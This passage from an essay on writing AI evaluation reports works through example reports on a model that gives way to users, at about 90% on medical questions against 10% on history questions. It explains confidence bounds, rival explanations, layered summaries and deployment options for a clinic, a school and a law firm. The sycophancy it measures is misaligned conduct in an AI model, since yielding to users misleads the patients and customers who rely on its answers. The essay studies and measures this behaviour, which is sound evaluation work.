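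| Rivals | The model gives way (a) on medical questions or (e) on long messages. |
| Margin | Still 6 bits. With one more term for length in place of an unused one, (e) takes as many bits as (a) and fits equally well. |
| Shared claims | For messages of the usual length in each subject, the rate is about 90% on medical questions and 10% on history questions, whatever the tone. |
| Disputed claims | Short medical questions: 90% under (a), 10% under (e). Long history questions: 10% under (a), 90% under (e). |
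| Precision | Polite users, medical questions: 9 of 10 (95% interval, 56% to nearly 100%). Angry users, history questions: 1 of 10 (0% to 45%). |
| Not tested | Why the model gives way |
| Next test | Ten short medical questions and ten long history questions |

The evaluator has replaced one disputed claim with another, but the new one matters to fewer readers. A clinic whose patients write messages of the usual length no longer needs to know which competing description is correct.

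She can also apply Reynolds's labels for particular customers. Suppose the clinic and the school each said in advance that they would accept a rate below 20%. The clinic's claim, about polite patients with medical questions, is defeated, because the one-sided lower bound for 9 of 10 is 61%. The school's claim, about angry pupils with history questions, is unresolved, because the upper bound for 1 of 10 is 39%. If the school's test had 60 runs and the same 10% rate, the upper bound would fall below 20%.

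More runs of the same kind were useless for choosing among the original four descriptions, but they would now help the school by narrowing the range for the overall rate. Earlier, the overall rate in an equal mix could be anywhere from 21% to 79%, mostly because of the missing combinations. Combining the limits of all four intervals now gives a range of 35% to 65%, and all of the remaining width comes from sampling error.

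### Are such reports too long or too hedged to use?

A manager who has to decide about a model this week may not want a table of rival descriptions. Some evidence supports this objection about length. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual forms and checklists burden evaluators and duplicate work, and that evaluators have not widely adopted such documentation. Their figure of 10.7% for the median benchmark suggests that a longer form could leave more fields empty. Reynolds's full declaration has thirteen fields, and a broad test like the law firm's takes many hours of lawyers' time.

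Part of the answer is to write for several kinds of reader. The summaries in the two example reports are about 40 words long, and a busy reader can stop there. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and developers, and Evaluation Cards has separate displays for research and policy readers. Software can also fill in fields such as the model version and settings. Reynolds expects machines to help compare records, but not to help judge which differences could plausibly change a result. An evaluator with little time should therefore spend it on the rival descriptions and the next test.

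Stating a specific uncertainty helps a reader make a decision more than vague caution does. "The model may be sycophantic in some contexts" is cautious but nearly useless. The first example report states that the model's behaviour with polite patients is unknown and that ten runs would probably settle the matter, so the clinic can order those runs or decide not to wait for them.

If the law firm can't wait for the question to be resolved, it doesn't have to reject the assistant because of an "unresolved" label. Reynolds separates the evidence from the choice of policy and gives the firm four options: no assistant, search suggestions only, drafts with full review, and drafts with a lighter check. The firm could use the assistant only for search suggestions on notice-period requests, and for drafts with full review on termination clauses. A smaller firm could start with an audit of closed files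 and a trial in which no client sees the output, and then authorise only a narrow use.

Evaluators and developers can abuse careful formats. An evaluator can narrow a failing claim until it passes, and Reynolds accepts that committing to the claim in advance limits this but doesn't prevent it. A developer could also obscure a clear bad result by listing many far-fetched rival descriptions. Readers can guard against this by checking whether each rival predicts something different for their own use, and whether the developer has tested it. In the second example report, the rival description about message length gives the clinic no reason to dismiss the 90% rate for its patients.

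There is also little direct evidence that these reports improve decisions. Reynolds proposes testing this by comparing how well evaluators detect failures and revise their claims with and without the audit. The trial guidelines have not had a systematic pilot either. An evaluator could run a small test herself by checking whether customers predict held-back cases better from the summary and table than from the generic sentence.
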